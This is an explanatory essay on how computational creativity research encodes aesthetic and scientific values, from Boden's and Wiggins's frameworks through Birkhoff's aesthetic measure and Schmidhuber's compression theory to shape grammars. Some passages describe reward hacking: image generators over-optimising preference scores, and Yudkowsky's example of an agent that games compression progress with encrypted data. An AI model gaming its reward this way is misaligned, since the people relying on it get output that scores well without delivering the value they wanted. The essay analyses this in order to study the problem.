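# Writing Down Aesthetic and Scientific Values for Programs to Apply

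## The question and the concepts it needs

Computational creativity is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs whose output people would call creative if a person had produced it. Such programs compose music, draw, propose mathematical conjectures and look for laws in experimental data. Each can produce far more than anyone would want to keep, so each needs a standard for telling good results from poor ones. People apply such standards all the time, mostly without stating them. Researchers who want a program to apply them have to supply them somehow, and their methods differ a good deal in how much of the standard is written down.

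A fugue is a piece in which several voices take up one short theme in turn. Someone who knows Bach's keyboard music can often hear within a few bars whether an unfamiliar fugue is in his style. If a friend asks what she likes about it, she can say something about the theme or the way the tension builds, but her remarks will also fit many dull fugues. A program needs something stricter, a procedure that takes the notes as input and returns a verdict. Recognizing the style looks like the easiest part to compute. Ian Cross, who studies music and cognition, observes that Bach's music seems complex yet "lawful", and that Bach left many pieces of the same kind, such as the chorales, on which to test a proposed rule. But such rules determine only whether a piece belongs to the style, not whether it is any good.

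### Boden's argument

Margaret Boden, whom the University of Sussex called a pioneering figure in cognitive science and AI in its *Obituary* (2025), addressed this problem in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1998. She held that AI would have less difficulty modelling the generation of new ideas than automating their evaluation. The claim depends on her definition of creativity. She considers an idea creative only if it is novel, surprising and valuable, where "valuable" covers the interesting, the useful and the beautiful. The idea need only be new to the mind or program that has it, even if someone else had it centuries before.

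She distinguished three ways of arriving at such an idea. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as a pun or a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity takes place inside a conceptual space, her term for a culturally accepted style of thinking whose rules define what belongs to it. A composer or chemist searches the space for things that the rules allow and that are new to them. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, making possible ideas that the old space excluded. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, gives the example of Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring. While chemists assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, they could not have found a ring by searching among strings. Later writers have kept these terms. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) classes move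 37 of the Go program AlphaGo as exploratory and Einstein's relativity as transformational. The boundary is not sharp, since even a trivial rule change allows something new, and Boden left it to judgement whether a given change is a tweak or a transformation.

Evaluation matters because the definition of creativity includes value. A program that alters its own rules at random will produce novel results, but the process isn't creative if those results are of no interest. Karl Sims's 1991 graphics program, which Boden discusses, for example, has no standard of quality. It can nest one image-generating program inside another, and the results often bear no resemblance to the images they descend from. Sims did not know which visual properties to make the program select for, so a person looks at twelve images at a time and picks one or two from which to breed the next batch.

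A program could do without this person if it recognised its own failures and dropped the changes that led to them. Boden saw no reason in principle why future programs could not do this. But the programmer must first identify the relevant values and then express them clearly enough to implement. In her view, this is necessary even if the standard evolves while the program runs, because the system must still recognise the features the standard refers to. A value has an explicit encoding when someone has written it as a formula, a rule or a sentence that a person can read and a program can apply.

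A programmer can avoid some of this work by defining an accepted conceptual space so well that people value whatever the program generates inside it. In such an implicit encoding, no one has stated the value, but the program's output satisfies it because of the rules or examples used to build the program. Boden's examples were Harold Cohen's drawing program AARON and a grammar that generates houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright. Implicit encoding relies on judgments a culture has already made, so it does not extend to transformation, which produces items outside the region the culture had accepted. Boden concluded that these items need types of evaluation at least partly different from those implicit in the old space or previously made explicit.

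This part of the argument is hard to reconcile with what she wrote about Bach. She thought it even harder to express what we like about a Bach fugue than to recognise something as an acceptable member of the category. If so, acceptability and goodness are different properties, and a definition of acceptability can replace a definition of goodness only where nearly everything acceptable is also good. That may well be true of Wright's houses, because the grammar reproduces one gifted architect's decisions. It is doubtful for fugues in general, since students regularly write correct but forgettable ones.

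Boden argued that justifying our reliance on criteria that match people's judgements, or even explaining what causes it, is even harder than finding them, because liking and disliking have a lot to do with motivation and emotion, about which the AI of 1998 had almost nothing to offer. This is perhaps less serious for a program that only applies the criteria, because a correct list works whether or not anyone can explain why it is correct. The lack of an explanation does matter when someone has to extend the list to a new kind of case, as happens after a transformation.

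Values also change. Boden mentioned the fashion industry and noted that even Bach, Mozart and Donne were neglected or criticised at times. She thought the scientific criteria of elegance, coherence and experimental verification varied less, but were still not easy to define or implement. The team behind BACON, a family of programs that look for simple laws in data, had tried to do this for certain sorts of mathematical symmetry. Social judgement also plays a part in science. In her example, the discovery of dinosaurs concluded several years of negotiation, which was partly scientific and partly political and nationalistic. She claimed that what scientists count as a discovery depends "largely" on values that no one has articulated. One episode cannot support the word "largely", but even if such values play only some part, they are a problem for a program, because its makers cannot explicitly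 encode a standard they are unaware of.

### Wiggins's framework

A common complaint about Boden's account was that it lacked detail. Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, tried to supply the detail by separating things that she had run together. He begins with a universe U of all possible items, finished and unfinished, including an empty item from which a search can start. A set of rules R then picks out the conceptual space C. Each item x receives a number between 0 and 1 under these rules, and Wiggins treats 0.5 or more as membership:

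C = { x in U : R(x) ≥ 0.5 }

Another set of rules, T, describes how a particular creator searches. T turns one ordered list of candidates into another, and applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty item, gives everything that this creator can reach. The last set of rules, E, is the evaluation function, which a program uses to score how good a candidate is, as distinct from whether it belongs to the style.

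Boden's informal rules covered both R and T. Wiggins separates them because two people can work in the same style with very different success. An expert organist can harmonise a chorale at sight in Bach's manner, while a beginner struggles with the same exercise. They share R, the rules of Bach's harmony, but differ in T. E is separate from R because, as the fugues suggested, something can belong to a kind without being a valued example of it.

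Separate parts can fail to match, and Wiggins names these failures. If nothing in U passes E, the failure is hopeless uninspiration, and only the system's designer can help. If nothing in C passes E, it is conceptual uninspiration. Wiggins regards this as a sign of a badly formed system, because rules meant to define a creative domain should admit something worth having. In generative uninspiration, the space may contain items that pass E, but the creator searches in the wrong place and never reaches them. The usual remedy is to change the search technique.

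The search may also produce items outside C. Wiggins calls this aberration, a deliberate allusion to the hostility that changes of style often meet. If all of these items pass E, the aberration is perfect, and R should expand to include them. If none pass, it is pointless, and T should be corrected so that it stops producing them. If only some pass, it is productive, and both sets of rules should change, R to include the good items and T to avoid the bad ones.

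None of this is possible if E merely repeats R. An item outside the space could then never score well, so the program would have no reason to revise its rules, and a finite space would eventually run out. Wiggins therefore requires E to be independent of R. In his example of benzene, Kekulé's ring broke the existing rules about molecules (R). But theories were judged by whether they explained the chemical data (E), without reference to strings or rings, so the old E favoured the new R.

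This partly answers Boden's claim that a transformed space needs a different kind of evaluation. An evaluation function can still apply after the rules change if it tests for something defined independently of the style, such as agreement with data, but it may not if it developed along with the style. For example, it is hard to know what a standard for the handling of voices in a fugue would return for music that has no distinct voices. Much of what people value in the arts seems to be tied to a style in this way.

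Wiggins also argued that transformation is itself a kind of exploration, in which the creator searches among possible sets of rules instead of among items. Boden replied in 2009 that a real distinction remains, because exploration leaves the initial rules of the search alone and transformation alters some of them. The dispute makes little difference to the problem of value, because a search among sets of rules still needs a way to score them. As a minimum, Wiggins counts a change of rules as valuable if it admits new items that pass the original E. The value of a change therefore depends on E, and he expressly declined to discuss what E should contain. According to *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026), how outside observers could test for transformational creativity is an open and potentially unsolvable problem, and merely specifying the larger space for such a test is already a transformational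 task.

### The substitution test

With these sets in hand, Boden's suggestion that a style can carry its values implicitly becomes a question with a numerical answer. Let A be the set of items in U that pass E. A programmer who leaves out E and relies on R alone is using C as a substitute for A. Two proportions measure how good a substitute it is:

yield = |C ∩ A| / |C|

coverage = |C ∩ A| / |A|

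Yield is the share of items admitted by R that also pass E. If yield is close to 1, the program can output whatever it finds in the space and people will rarely object. Coverage is the share of items passing E that R admits. If coverage is low, a program confined to the style misses most of what people would have valued.

Graeme Ritchie (2001), in *Assessing Creativity*, had already come close to both yield and coverage. He gave each item that a program produces two ratings, one for how typical it is of the genre and one for its quality. One of his fourteen criteria is the proportion of typical items that are also of high quality. This is yield, computed over a program's output instead of the whole space. Elsewhere he proposed, as a rough description of exploratory creativity, that all the valuable items a program produces fall within the norms of the genre, which is a coverage of 1 over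 that output.

Kim Binsted and her colleagues collected ratings of these two kinds when they tested JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles from templates. They asked people whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Boden reports that children reliably distinguished jokes, including JAPE's, from non-jokes, but generally found jokes from published books funnier than the program's. The difference vanished once the riddles from the least successful templates were removed. Removing those templates narrows R and raises its yield, and no one has to write down what makes a riddle funny. Finding out which templates to remove does require the children's reactions, or something like them, but people have to apply E only once, because the narrower rules then exclude the weak templates.

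An example with invented numbers shows how one of the two proportions can rise as the other falls. It has a universe of 10,000 short pieces, of which 600 pass E, and three versions of the rules for a style, each stricter than the one before.

| Version of R | Pieces admitted | Of these, pass E | Yield | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,000 | 360 | 36% | 60% |
| Standard | 200 | 150 | 75% | 25% |
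| Strict | 80 | 76 | 95% | about 13% |

In this universe, 6% of pieces pass E, so even the loose rules exclude many of the pieces that E would reject. The strict rules exclude nearly all of them, but they also exclude 524 of the 600 good pieces. A programmer who wants reliable pastiche should choose the strict rules. They would be a poor choice for a program meant to find good music of any kind, because no change to its search within the space could recover the excluded pieces.

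The search method also matters. Suppose that T reaches only 40 of the 200 pieces that the standard rules admit, and that 10 of those 40 pass E. Listeners would then hear the program succeed a quarter of the time, although the yield of the style is 75%. Tests on a program's output therefore measure R and T together. The results also depend on whose taste E represents. If taste changes so that only 60 of the 200 pieces pass, the yield of the same rules falls to 30%. A programmer who has made E explicit can at least find and edit the outdated criterion, which isn't possible when the values are implicit. A realistic universe is far too large to count, so both proportions depend on how one draws the sample.

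### Description length and preference models

When a programmer does supply an evaluation function, it usually contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the value the programmer means. One family of proxies comes from the idea that beautiful or true things are in some sense simple. The description length of an object is the length of its shortest description in a given language. A melody of 64 notes that alternates between C and G takes 64 letters to write out note by note, but only five characters, "32×CG", in a notation with a sign for repetition. A melody of 64 notes chosen at random will usually have no description much shorter than itself.

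The choice of language affects the answer, since the descriptions of both melodies would be equally long in a notation without a repetition sign. For a general programming language, no procedure can find the shortest description in every case, so programs have to use a restricted notation or whatever length a particular compression method achieves. The definition is still a fully explicit encoding, because anyone can read it and dispute it, for instance by pointing out that it makes a single note repeated 64 times simpler than any fugue.

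A preference model takes the opposite course. Its makers do not define the value at all. They collect people's choices between pairs of items and train a model to predict them. The usual form is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item i a score s_i and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

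If two pictures have scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring picture about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes this as the typical objective for models that score images against a written request. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports training such a model on around 5 million votes between pairs of images from more than a hundred image generators, after filtering out careless voters and low-quality prompts.

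The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scale therefore has no fixed zero point, and a score cannot show that an item is good, only that people would tend to choose it over one with a lower score. The formula also gives each item a single score for everybody, so when tastes conflict, the score is a compromise that may match no one's taste.

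Preference models weaken one step in Boden's argument. She assumed that a programmer must express values before a program can use them, and that even an evolving standard depends on features that someone has implemented. A preference model extracts its own features from examples. It encodes values implicitly, as a grammar of Prairie houses does, but it encodes them in E, whereas Boden had located implicit values in R. It can also score items that belong to no accepted style, though how reliable those scores are for items unlike the examples is a separate question.

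### Ranking works and generating them

An evaluation function can rank existing works or guide a program's search for new ones. Success at ranking is weak evidence that a function will guide a search well.

An invented rule for fugues might award a point each time the theme enters. It might work tolerably on published fugues, if composers who manage many entries tend to be more skilful. The composers of published fugues also cared about much besides the number of entries and discarded their failures, so the rule can leave the other qualities of a good fugue unstated. A program that searches U for the highest score has no composer to ensure those qualities. It will add entries until there is room for nothing else, producing a fugue that scores higher than any Bach wrote.

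Suppose that an item's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. An item that scores s above the average then has a true value only s/2 above the average, on average. In a ranking of ordinary works, the errors are moderate and misplace some items, but a search for the highest score selects items with unusually large errors in their favour. Under these assumptions, true value still rises with the score on average. It need not rise if the errors are larger for strange items than for familiar ones, which is likely when people devised or trained the evaluation function on familiar items.

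Research on language models partly supports this. Developers call a preference model a reward model when they use it to train another program, and they commonly judge reward models by accuracy, the proportion of pairs of outputs that the model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that this measure may mislead, because benchmarks use ready-made outputs, while in training the reward model scores only what the program currently produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports such a case. Across the language models in its experiments, reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench2 tended to produce worse language models. These experiments concern text from chatbots, not works of art, and their measure of true quality is another scoring model, with win rates under a language-model judge as a check. However, the difference between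 ranking outputs well and guiding training well does not seem to depend on the subject matter.

Over-optimisation occurs when such a search goes so far that the score on the proxy continues to rise while the value it stood for levels off or falls. Work on image generators usually calls this reward hacking, and *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. In an experiment that *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes, researchers trained an image generator to raise its score under HPSv2, a model of human preferences. The score kept climbing, but at around step 160 the pictures became severely over-saturated. *AutoRubric-T2I* suggests that this can happen because standard reward models tend to give too much weight to bright lighting, high contrast and sharp detail. Such a bias may do little harm when a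 model only ranks finished pictures, but a generator can add contrast without limit to raise its score.

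## Formulas for beauty, from Birkhoff's ratio to data compression

George David Birkhoff tried to write an evaluation function for beauty by hand, decades before anyone could train a model on people's choices. He was an American mathematician (1884–1944), known mainly for his work on dynamical systems, and as a student he had puzzled over what makes a sequence of notes melodious. In the early 1930s, according to Science News, he spent a year travelling to study the art, music and poetry of various countries. His book *Aesthetic Measure* followed in 1933. It gives an object a value M, the ratio of its order O to its complexity C:

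M = O / C

Douchová (2015), in *Birkhoff's Aesthetic Measure*, reconstructs the theory of perception behind the ratio. Perceiving an object takes effort, which grows with its complexity, C. A feeling of value, M, rewards this effort, and the perceiver then realises that the object has some harmony or symmetry, which is its order, O. A more complex object therefore needs more order to have the same value as a simpler one. Birkhoff's general formula was M = f(O/C), but he never specified the function f and in practice used O/C itself.

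Birkhoff counted only what he called formal associations, which come from basic properties of the object. Symmetry, repetition and balance count positively, and dissonance counts negatively. He called all other associations "connotative", including thoughts of the object's use, and left them out of M, although he accepted that they affect the experience. He also defined O and C separately for each narrow class of objects, so the formula only compares objects within a class, such as two vases or two melodies.

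### The formula for polygons

For polygons of similar size, ignoring colour and material, Birkhoff set

M = (V + E + R + HV − F) / C

| Term | What it measures | Values |
|---|---|---|
| C | Straight lines needed to contain all the sides | 3 or more |
| V | Symmetry about a vertical axis | 1 if present, otherwise 0 |
| E | Visual balance | 1 if secure, 0 if precarious, −1 if absent; always 1 when V is 1 |
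| R | Rotational symmetry | For a shape with vertical symmetry, half the number of rotations in a full turn that leave it looking the same, up to 3; for other shapes usually 1 or 0 |
| HV | Fit to a grid | 2 if every side is horizontal or vertical, 1 for some looser fits, otherwise 0 |
| F | Faults, such as angles under 20° or corners very close together | 0 for none, 1 for one, 2 for more |

A square resting on one side has C = 4. It has vertical symmetry and balance (V = 1, E = 1), looks the same after each quarter turn (R = 4/2 = 2), fits the grid perfectly (HV = 2) and has no faults. Its measure is 6/4 = 1.5. An equilateral triangle resting on its base has C = 3, V = 1 and E = 1. It looks the same after each third of a turn (R = 3/2), has slanted sides (HV = 0) and has no faults. Its measure is 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Tipping the square onto one corner lowers HV to 1 and the measure to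 1.25.

No polygon scores higher than the upright square on Birkhoff's measure. Order can never exceed 7, so a shape with five or more lines scores at most 1.4. The best triangle, the equilateral, also scores below the square, and Douchová shows that no other four-line shape scores higher than the square. Birkhoff noticed this "theorem" himself and warned that such mathematics becomes "a mere game if carried too far". The cap on order also means that a regular polygon with 70 sides, which most people would take for a circle, cannot score above 0.1.

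The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had ranked polygons in 1725 by their "uniformity amidst variety". *Uniformity, Variety, and the Beauty of Polygons* explains that only uniformity counts when one compares a regular pentagon with irregular ones. Hutcheson ranked regular figures with different numbers of sides by variety, putting the hexagon above the square and the square above the triangle. Birkhoff's rules also put the square above the triangle, but they give the regular hexagon a measure of 1, below both. Both men valued order, but Hutcheson treated complexity as a merit and Birkhoff treated it as a flaw.

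Encoding all of this explicitly takes many decisions. The theory of effort and reward does not determine that rotational symmetry can earn three points and vertical symmetry only one. Birkhoff's formula for the order of a poem likewise adds points for alliteration and assonance, gives double weight to rhyme and musical sounds, and subtracts points for too much alliteration or too many consonants. Some lines by Tennyson scored 0.77, and a short poem that Birkhoff wrote on these principles scored 0.62. However, he did not recommend the square for cinema screens, because he thought a frame should be neutral and avoid obvious ratios such as 1 to 1. To apply his measure sensibly, Birkhoff needed a further judgement that it did not contain.

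### Tests of the ratio

Birkhoff never tested the formula, as the art magazine Studio International (1972) pointed out. He judged by eye whether M agreed with beauty. Psychologists including R. C. Davis (1936), J. G. Beebe-Center and C. C. Pratt (1937), D. J. Wilson (1939) and Hans Eysenck (1941) soon tested it on other people. They typically asked volunteers which shapes they preferred and looked for a correlation with M. Eysenck found only low correlations for polygons. Douchová concludes that none of the results in this literature supported the measure, while Dumitrescu reports that some researchers confirmed the formula and others challenged it.

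Eysenck concluded from his own experiments that complexity adds to beauty, and proposed a rival formula:

M = O × C

Replacing division with multiplication changes the ranking of even a few simple shapes. These figures use Birkhoff's definitions of O and C for both formulas.

| Shape | O | C | Birkhoff: O/C | Eysenck: O × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright square | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 24 |
| Upright rectangle | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 20 |
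| Equilateral triangle | 3.5 | 3 | 1.17 | 10.5 |
| Six-pointed star | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 36 |

Later experiments support the numerator of Birkhoff's ratio, order, better than its denominator, complexity. In *Geometric Regularity, Symmetry and the Perceived Beauty of Simple Shapes*, Friedenberg (2018) asked undergraduates to rate triangles and then quadrilaterals. Ratings rose with regularity, and among the triangles they were highest for symmetric ones. But *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape* (2015) found that people preferred polygons with longer outlines and more concavities, both of which make a shape more complex. Phillips and colleagues (2010) found a preference for objects that were either very simple or very complex. If order stays fixed, neither dividing it by complexity nor multiplying the two produces this pattern.

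Under Birkhoff's ratio, an extra unit of order adds less beauty to a complex object than to a simple one, while under Eysenck's product it adds more. Van Geert and Wagemans (2021) had people choose between pairs of images and found that order and complexity were each related to appreciation, with no interaction between them. This is only limited evidence against both formulas, because taking logarithms turns either one into a sum, and no one knows which scale of liking is right. Van Geert and Wagemans had earlier described the field's literature as "diffuse and contradictory" in their review, *Order, complexity, and aesthetic appreciation* (2020).

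Beauty is hard to capture in a formula partly because people's tastes differ. Eysenck and Maureen Castle found that artists preferred simple polygons and that people without artistic training preferred complex ones, according to Studio International. Douchová describes experiments with the opposite result, in which artists were less interested in highly regular objects. Average ratings from large groups are more consistent. In *Cultural Relativity in Aesthetic Judgments* (1971), 179 British students rated 131 designs and 135 polygons, and 115 Japanese students rated one set or the other. The two groups' average ratings correlated highly. Average taste in polygons therefore seems fairly stable, at least among students, so a formula could try to predict it, although Birkhoff's does not succeed.

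The test with the clearest numbers used vases. Birkhoff's complexity for a vase is the number of characteristic points on its outline, such as the ends, the widest and narrowest places, and the points where the curve changes direction. Its order is the number of independent distances between these points that are in the ratio 1:1 or 1:2. For *On the beauty of vases* (2023), Hübner and Ufken drew 25 simple vases by combining five outline curves with five widths, and had 60 people, mostly students, rate them on a scale of 1 to 100. Average ratings ranged from 15 to 71. Their correlation with M was 0.20, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few vases.

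The formula could hardly have done better, since M took only two values across the whole set. A vase that just misses a 1:2 ratio gets no more credit than one that misses it widely. When Hübner and Ufken used an extended version that gives partial credit for near misses, the correlation rose to 0.48. They then dropped ideal ratios and fitted a smooth function of width and curvature to the ratings. It accounted for 96% of the variation in the averages. That figure somewhat overstates the function's accuracy, because Hübner and Ufken fitted its nine coefficients to the same 25 vases they judged it on. Still, it suggests that people's average liking for these outlines follows their geometry closely, and that Birkhoff chose the wrong geometric features.

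Hübner and Ufken also noticed that the four vases with the narrowest necks relative to their widest part received the lowest ratings. They suggest that the worst of these looked fragile, hard to grasp and suited to only a single flower. Birkhoff had required, for practical reasons, that a vase's narrowest width be at least an eighth of its height, but he kept this requirement out of M. If people disliked these vases because they looked useless, a connotative association affected how they judged even a bare outline.

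Birkhoff's defenders can fairly reply that psychologists measured which objects people prefer, whereas Birkhoff wanted a judgement about the object itself. Someone may recognise that a vase is beautiful and still not want it. Harold McWhinnie drew this distinction in his 1968 survey of the tests, and Douchová concludes that the negative results need careful re-evaluation. But if ratings do not test the formula, its supporters need other evidence that does, and Birkhoff's own agreement with it is not enough.

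### Beauty as a short description

In the 1950s and 1960s, Abraham Moles in France and Max Bense in Germany redefined Birkhoff's order and complexity using the new field of information theory. Moles replaced order with redundancy, the predictable part of a message, and complexity with unpredictability. Like Eysenck, he multiplied the two. His measure doesn't need hand-made lists of symmetries, because one can in principle calculate the redundancy of anything that can be written as a string of symbols.

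Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, took the idea further in "Low-Complexity Art" (1997), using description length. In his theory, the language of the description belongs to a particular observer. Among items that an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest description, given what the observer already knows and how the observer encodes information. If L_t(x) is the number of bits that the observer needs for item x at time t, then

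beauty of x at time t = −L_t(x)

Beauty in this sense is not the same as interest. Observers learn, and as they discover regularities they need fewer bits for the same item. Schmidhuber identifies interest with that saving:

interest of x between t and t + 1 = L_t(x) − L_{t+1}(x)

In continuous time, interest is the rate at which beauty increases.

As an invented example, suppose that three recordings each take 1,000 bits to store without compression. The first is random noise, which the listener needs 1,000 bits to encode both before and after hearing it. The second is a nursery tune she knows by heart, which takes her 100 bits both times. The third is an unfamiliar canon, a piece in which one voice copies another. It takes her 700 bits at first, but only 400 once she notices that the second voice repeats the first a bar later. Only the canon is interesting, because she saves 300 bits by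 discovering its pattern. This account is more plausible than a preference for simplicity alone, since people tire of simple things they know well. Van Geert and Wagemans report a loosely similar division. Their participants found images high in both order and complexity more fascinating, and images with high order and low complexity more soothing.

Schmidhuber means the theory to cover science as well as art. A mathematician enjoys a short proof. An astronomer who finds a law of planetary motion can replace a long table of positions with the law and a few starting values, and the bits saved measure how interesting the discovery was. He also proposed rewarding artificial agents for such savings. An agent that seeks compression progress should look for data with regularities it can learn but has not yet learned, and avoid both noise, which it can never compress, and data it has already mastered.

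The nursery tune is still more beautiful than the canon by this measure, at 100 bits against 400, and Schmidhuber avoids this conclusion only if the listener does not regard the two as comparable. Birkhoff confined himself to narrow classes for a similar reason. Schmidhuber's theory is less explicit here than in its formulas, because it leaves the observer to sort items into such classes.

The observer's method of encoding matters even more. Someone who has heard a lot of Bach needs few bits to encode the phrases he used often, while a newcomer has to encode each one separately. The formula is short because L contains everything a listener has absorbed from a musical culture, so writing the formula down leaves much of the value's content implicit. A programmer who substitutes an ordinary file compressor for the listener can compute a score, but it will reflect the taste of an observer with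 no musical upbringing.

### Yudkowsky's encrypted data

In a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI. He expected it to motivate an AI to do science and make beautiful things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in the discussion that something much duller would satisfy the goal. His objection became a standard example in support of the position he defends in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

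An agent builds a device that encrypts a million zeros with a random secret key, say 256 bits long. Without the key, the result looks like noise, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device reveals the key. The agent can now describe the same data as "a million zeros, encrypted with this key", which takes a few hundred bits, so it has made nearly a million bits of compression progress. It can repeat this with a new key, and with a billion zeros instead of a million. An agent that maximized compression progress would prefer this to physics or music, because no scientific discovery saves so many bits with so little effort.

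Revealing the key to encrypted data would not help an ideal compressor shorten the data further, because it would already have found the shortest possible description. But an ideal compressor would also find every other regularity at once, so it could never make progress on anything. Schmidhuber's account of interest therefore needs an observer with limited abilities, and any observer too weak to break the encryption can be tricked this way.

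A defender might add a condition, such as excluding data that the agent has arranged for itself. That would disqualify the device, but also composing, since a composer arranges sounds in order to hear them. Someone would have to state a condition that separates compositions from encrypted zeros. Yudkowsky's larger claim is that human values have no short formula. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes beauty and aesthetic experience alongside knowledge, friendship and many others. The article maintains that a page of code could not encode this list, although it concedes that no one can establish this conclusively without first settling what makes something valuable. The encryption example supports a narrower conclusion, that this particular formula leaves out most of what people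 value in art and science.

The example of the encrypted zeros seems a decisive objection to using the compression formula as a goal, and it is a plain case of over-optimisation. Birkhoff's measure has the same problem, since a program that searched all polygons for the highest M would return upright squares. A description of human taste is easier to get right because it only has to fit the things people encounter, which don't include encrypted zeros. The compression formula could therefore be roughly right about why people enjoy canons and still be a terrible goal to give a powerful program.

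The example also casts some doubt on the description. If interest is simply the number of bits saved, a person watching the device should find the hundredth key as fascinating as the first, because each key is new and unlocks just as much, but in reality she would be bored by the third. Schmidhuber's best answer is probably that people never store such data bit by bit. They register "noise" and forget the details, so the key saves them almost nothing. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on a detailed account of how people encode what they perceive, which the formula does not supply.

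### Sibley and Beardsley on rules of taste

These failures might only mean that Birkhoff and Schmidhuber chose the wrong formulas, but the British philosopher Frank Sibley argued in "Aesthetic Concepts" (1959) that no such formula could state what it takes for a thing to be graceful. An older tradition had denied that taste follows rules at all. Spratt and Elgammal (2014), in *Computational Beauty*, quote Kant's view that a judgement of taste is not logical, and complain that programs which score images from chosen attributes narrow aesthetic judgement to pre-defined rules. Sibley added an argument about how particular words work.

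1. Applying words such as "graceful", "delicate" or "garish" takes taste, or a trained sensitivity. Applying words such as "curved" or "pale" takes only normal senses and intelligence. Sibley calls features of the former kind aesthetic and features of the latter kind non-aesthetic.
2. An object has its aesthetic features because of its non-aesthetic ones. A vase is graceful because of the line of its neck, and a slight change to that line can destroy the grace.
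3. If conditions governed "graceful", they would do so in one of the ways familiar from other words. "Square" has conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. "Intelligent" has no single necessary condition, but a person's abilities count only in its favour, and enough of them settle the matter. A contract is valid if it meets the standard conditions, unless some defeating circumstance such as fraud is present.
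4. "Graceful" works in none of these ways. Slenderness often helps to make a thing graceful, but it can also make a thing lanky, so it does not count only in one direction. However full a non-aesthetic description is, someone who accepts it can still ask whether the thing is graceful.
5. Therefore no set of non-aesthetic features is logically sufficient for grace.

Sibley allowed that some features can rule out an aesthetic word. For example, a painting entirely in pale pastels cannot be garish. He also accepted that features such as slenderness are typical of graceful things. He concluded only that no set of such features can guarantee that an aesthetic word applies.

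The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which Sibley supports with examples. A critic could in principle refute it with a set of features that guarantees a word like "graceful" applies, but no one has produced a convincing set. In 1973 the philosopher Ted Cohen attacked the first premise instead. He doubted that words can be sorted in this way, since almost anyone can pick out an obviously graceful line without special taste. Even if Cohen is right about easy cases, they do not yield a rule for the difficult ones.

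Monroe Beardsley, an American philosopher of art, held that criticism has general standards, which he named in *Aesthetics* (1958) as unity, complexity and intensity. In his view, a critic who calls a work good because it is unified must also count unity in favour of other works. He later specified that an increase in unity always improves a work if it does not reduce complexity or intensity. Other features, such as a touch of humour, are merits only where they contribute to one of these three.

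Sibley and Beardsley disagree less than this suggests, because they describe separate steps in a judgement. Sibley denies that one can derive aesthetic features from non-aesthetic ones by rule. Beardsley judges a work by features such as unity and intensity, which a critic already needs some sensitivity to recognise. One can accept both positions, and Sibley himself later defended general criteria of aesthetic merit. A programmer who accepts both has a short, plausible list of what to reward, but also a reason to doubt that anyone can define its items in terms of notes or pixels. Birkhoff attempted both steps. He defined order, which is something like unity, in geometric terms, and his ratio turns it into a verdict, though it lowers a work's score for complexity, which Beardsley counts as a merit.

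A formula that predicted ratings very well, as Hübner and Ufken's fitted function does for their 25 vases, would show that, within its range, people's responses vary with non-aesthetic features in an orderly way. Sibley could accept this, since on his account aesthetic features depend on non-aesthetic ones. He thought that a person who lacked the relevant sensitivity and relied on such generalisations might often be right about which things are graceful. But that person would be guessing from the evidence rather than seeing the grace, as other people do. In *Special and General Computational Aesthetics*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between predicting people's evaluations and explaining how they form them.

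The formula would not show that its features are sufficient for beauty in the way that four equal sides and four right angles are sufficient for being square. Anyone who denies that such a figure is square has misunderstood the word, but a person can find the vase with the highest predicted rating dull without misunderstanding "beautiful", even if everyone else likes it. The ratings would also be only indirect evidence about whether a vase is "graceful", because Hübner and Ufken asked people how much they liked each vase, and someone can like a squat vase without thinking it graceful.

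Sibley's conclusion is therefore compatible with a very accurate program. If grace depends entirely on an image's non-aesthetic features, then for images of a fixed size some function maps the pixels to the correct judgments of grace, even if that function is only an enormous table. Sibley's argument does not rule out a program that approximates this function from examples, as models that learn to score images try to do. It does give a reason to expect exceptions to any short list of features that a person could write down, especially among objects unlike those the list was based on.

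## Styles written as rules for houses, music and drawings

A programmer who cannot say what makes a vase graceful may still be able to describe an admired style precisely enough for a program to make more works in it. Boden thought that the rules of such a style (R) could sometimes replace stated values (E). Yield and coverage measure how well the rules do this. Architects, composers and artists have tried the method on styles from Renaissance villas to bebop, and a few then loosened the rules.

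### How a shape grammar produces a plan

George Stiny and James Gips introduced shape grammars in the early 1970s. A shape grammar generates drawings much as rules of syntax generate sentences. It has a starting shape and a list of rules, each with a left side and a right side. Where the left side matches part of the current drawing, the user may replace that part with the right side. Rules can also attach labels that control which rules the user may apply next. A design is finished only when the user has erased every label. In a parametric grammar the shapes have variable dimensions, so one rule covers rooms of many sizes.

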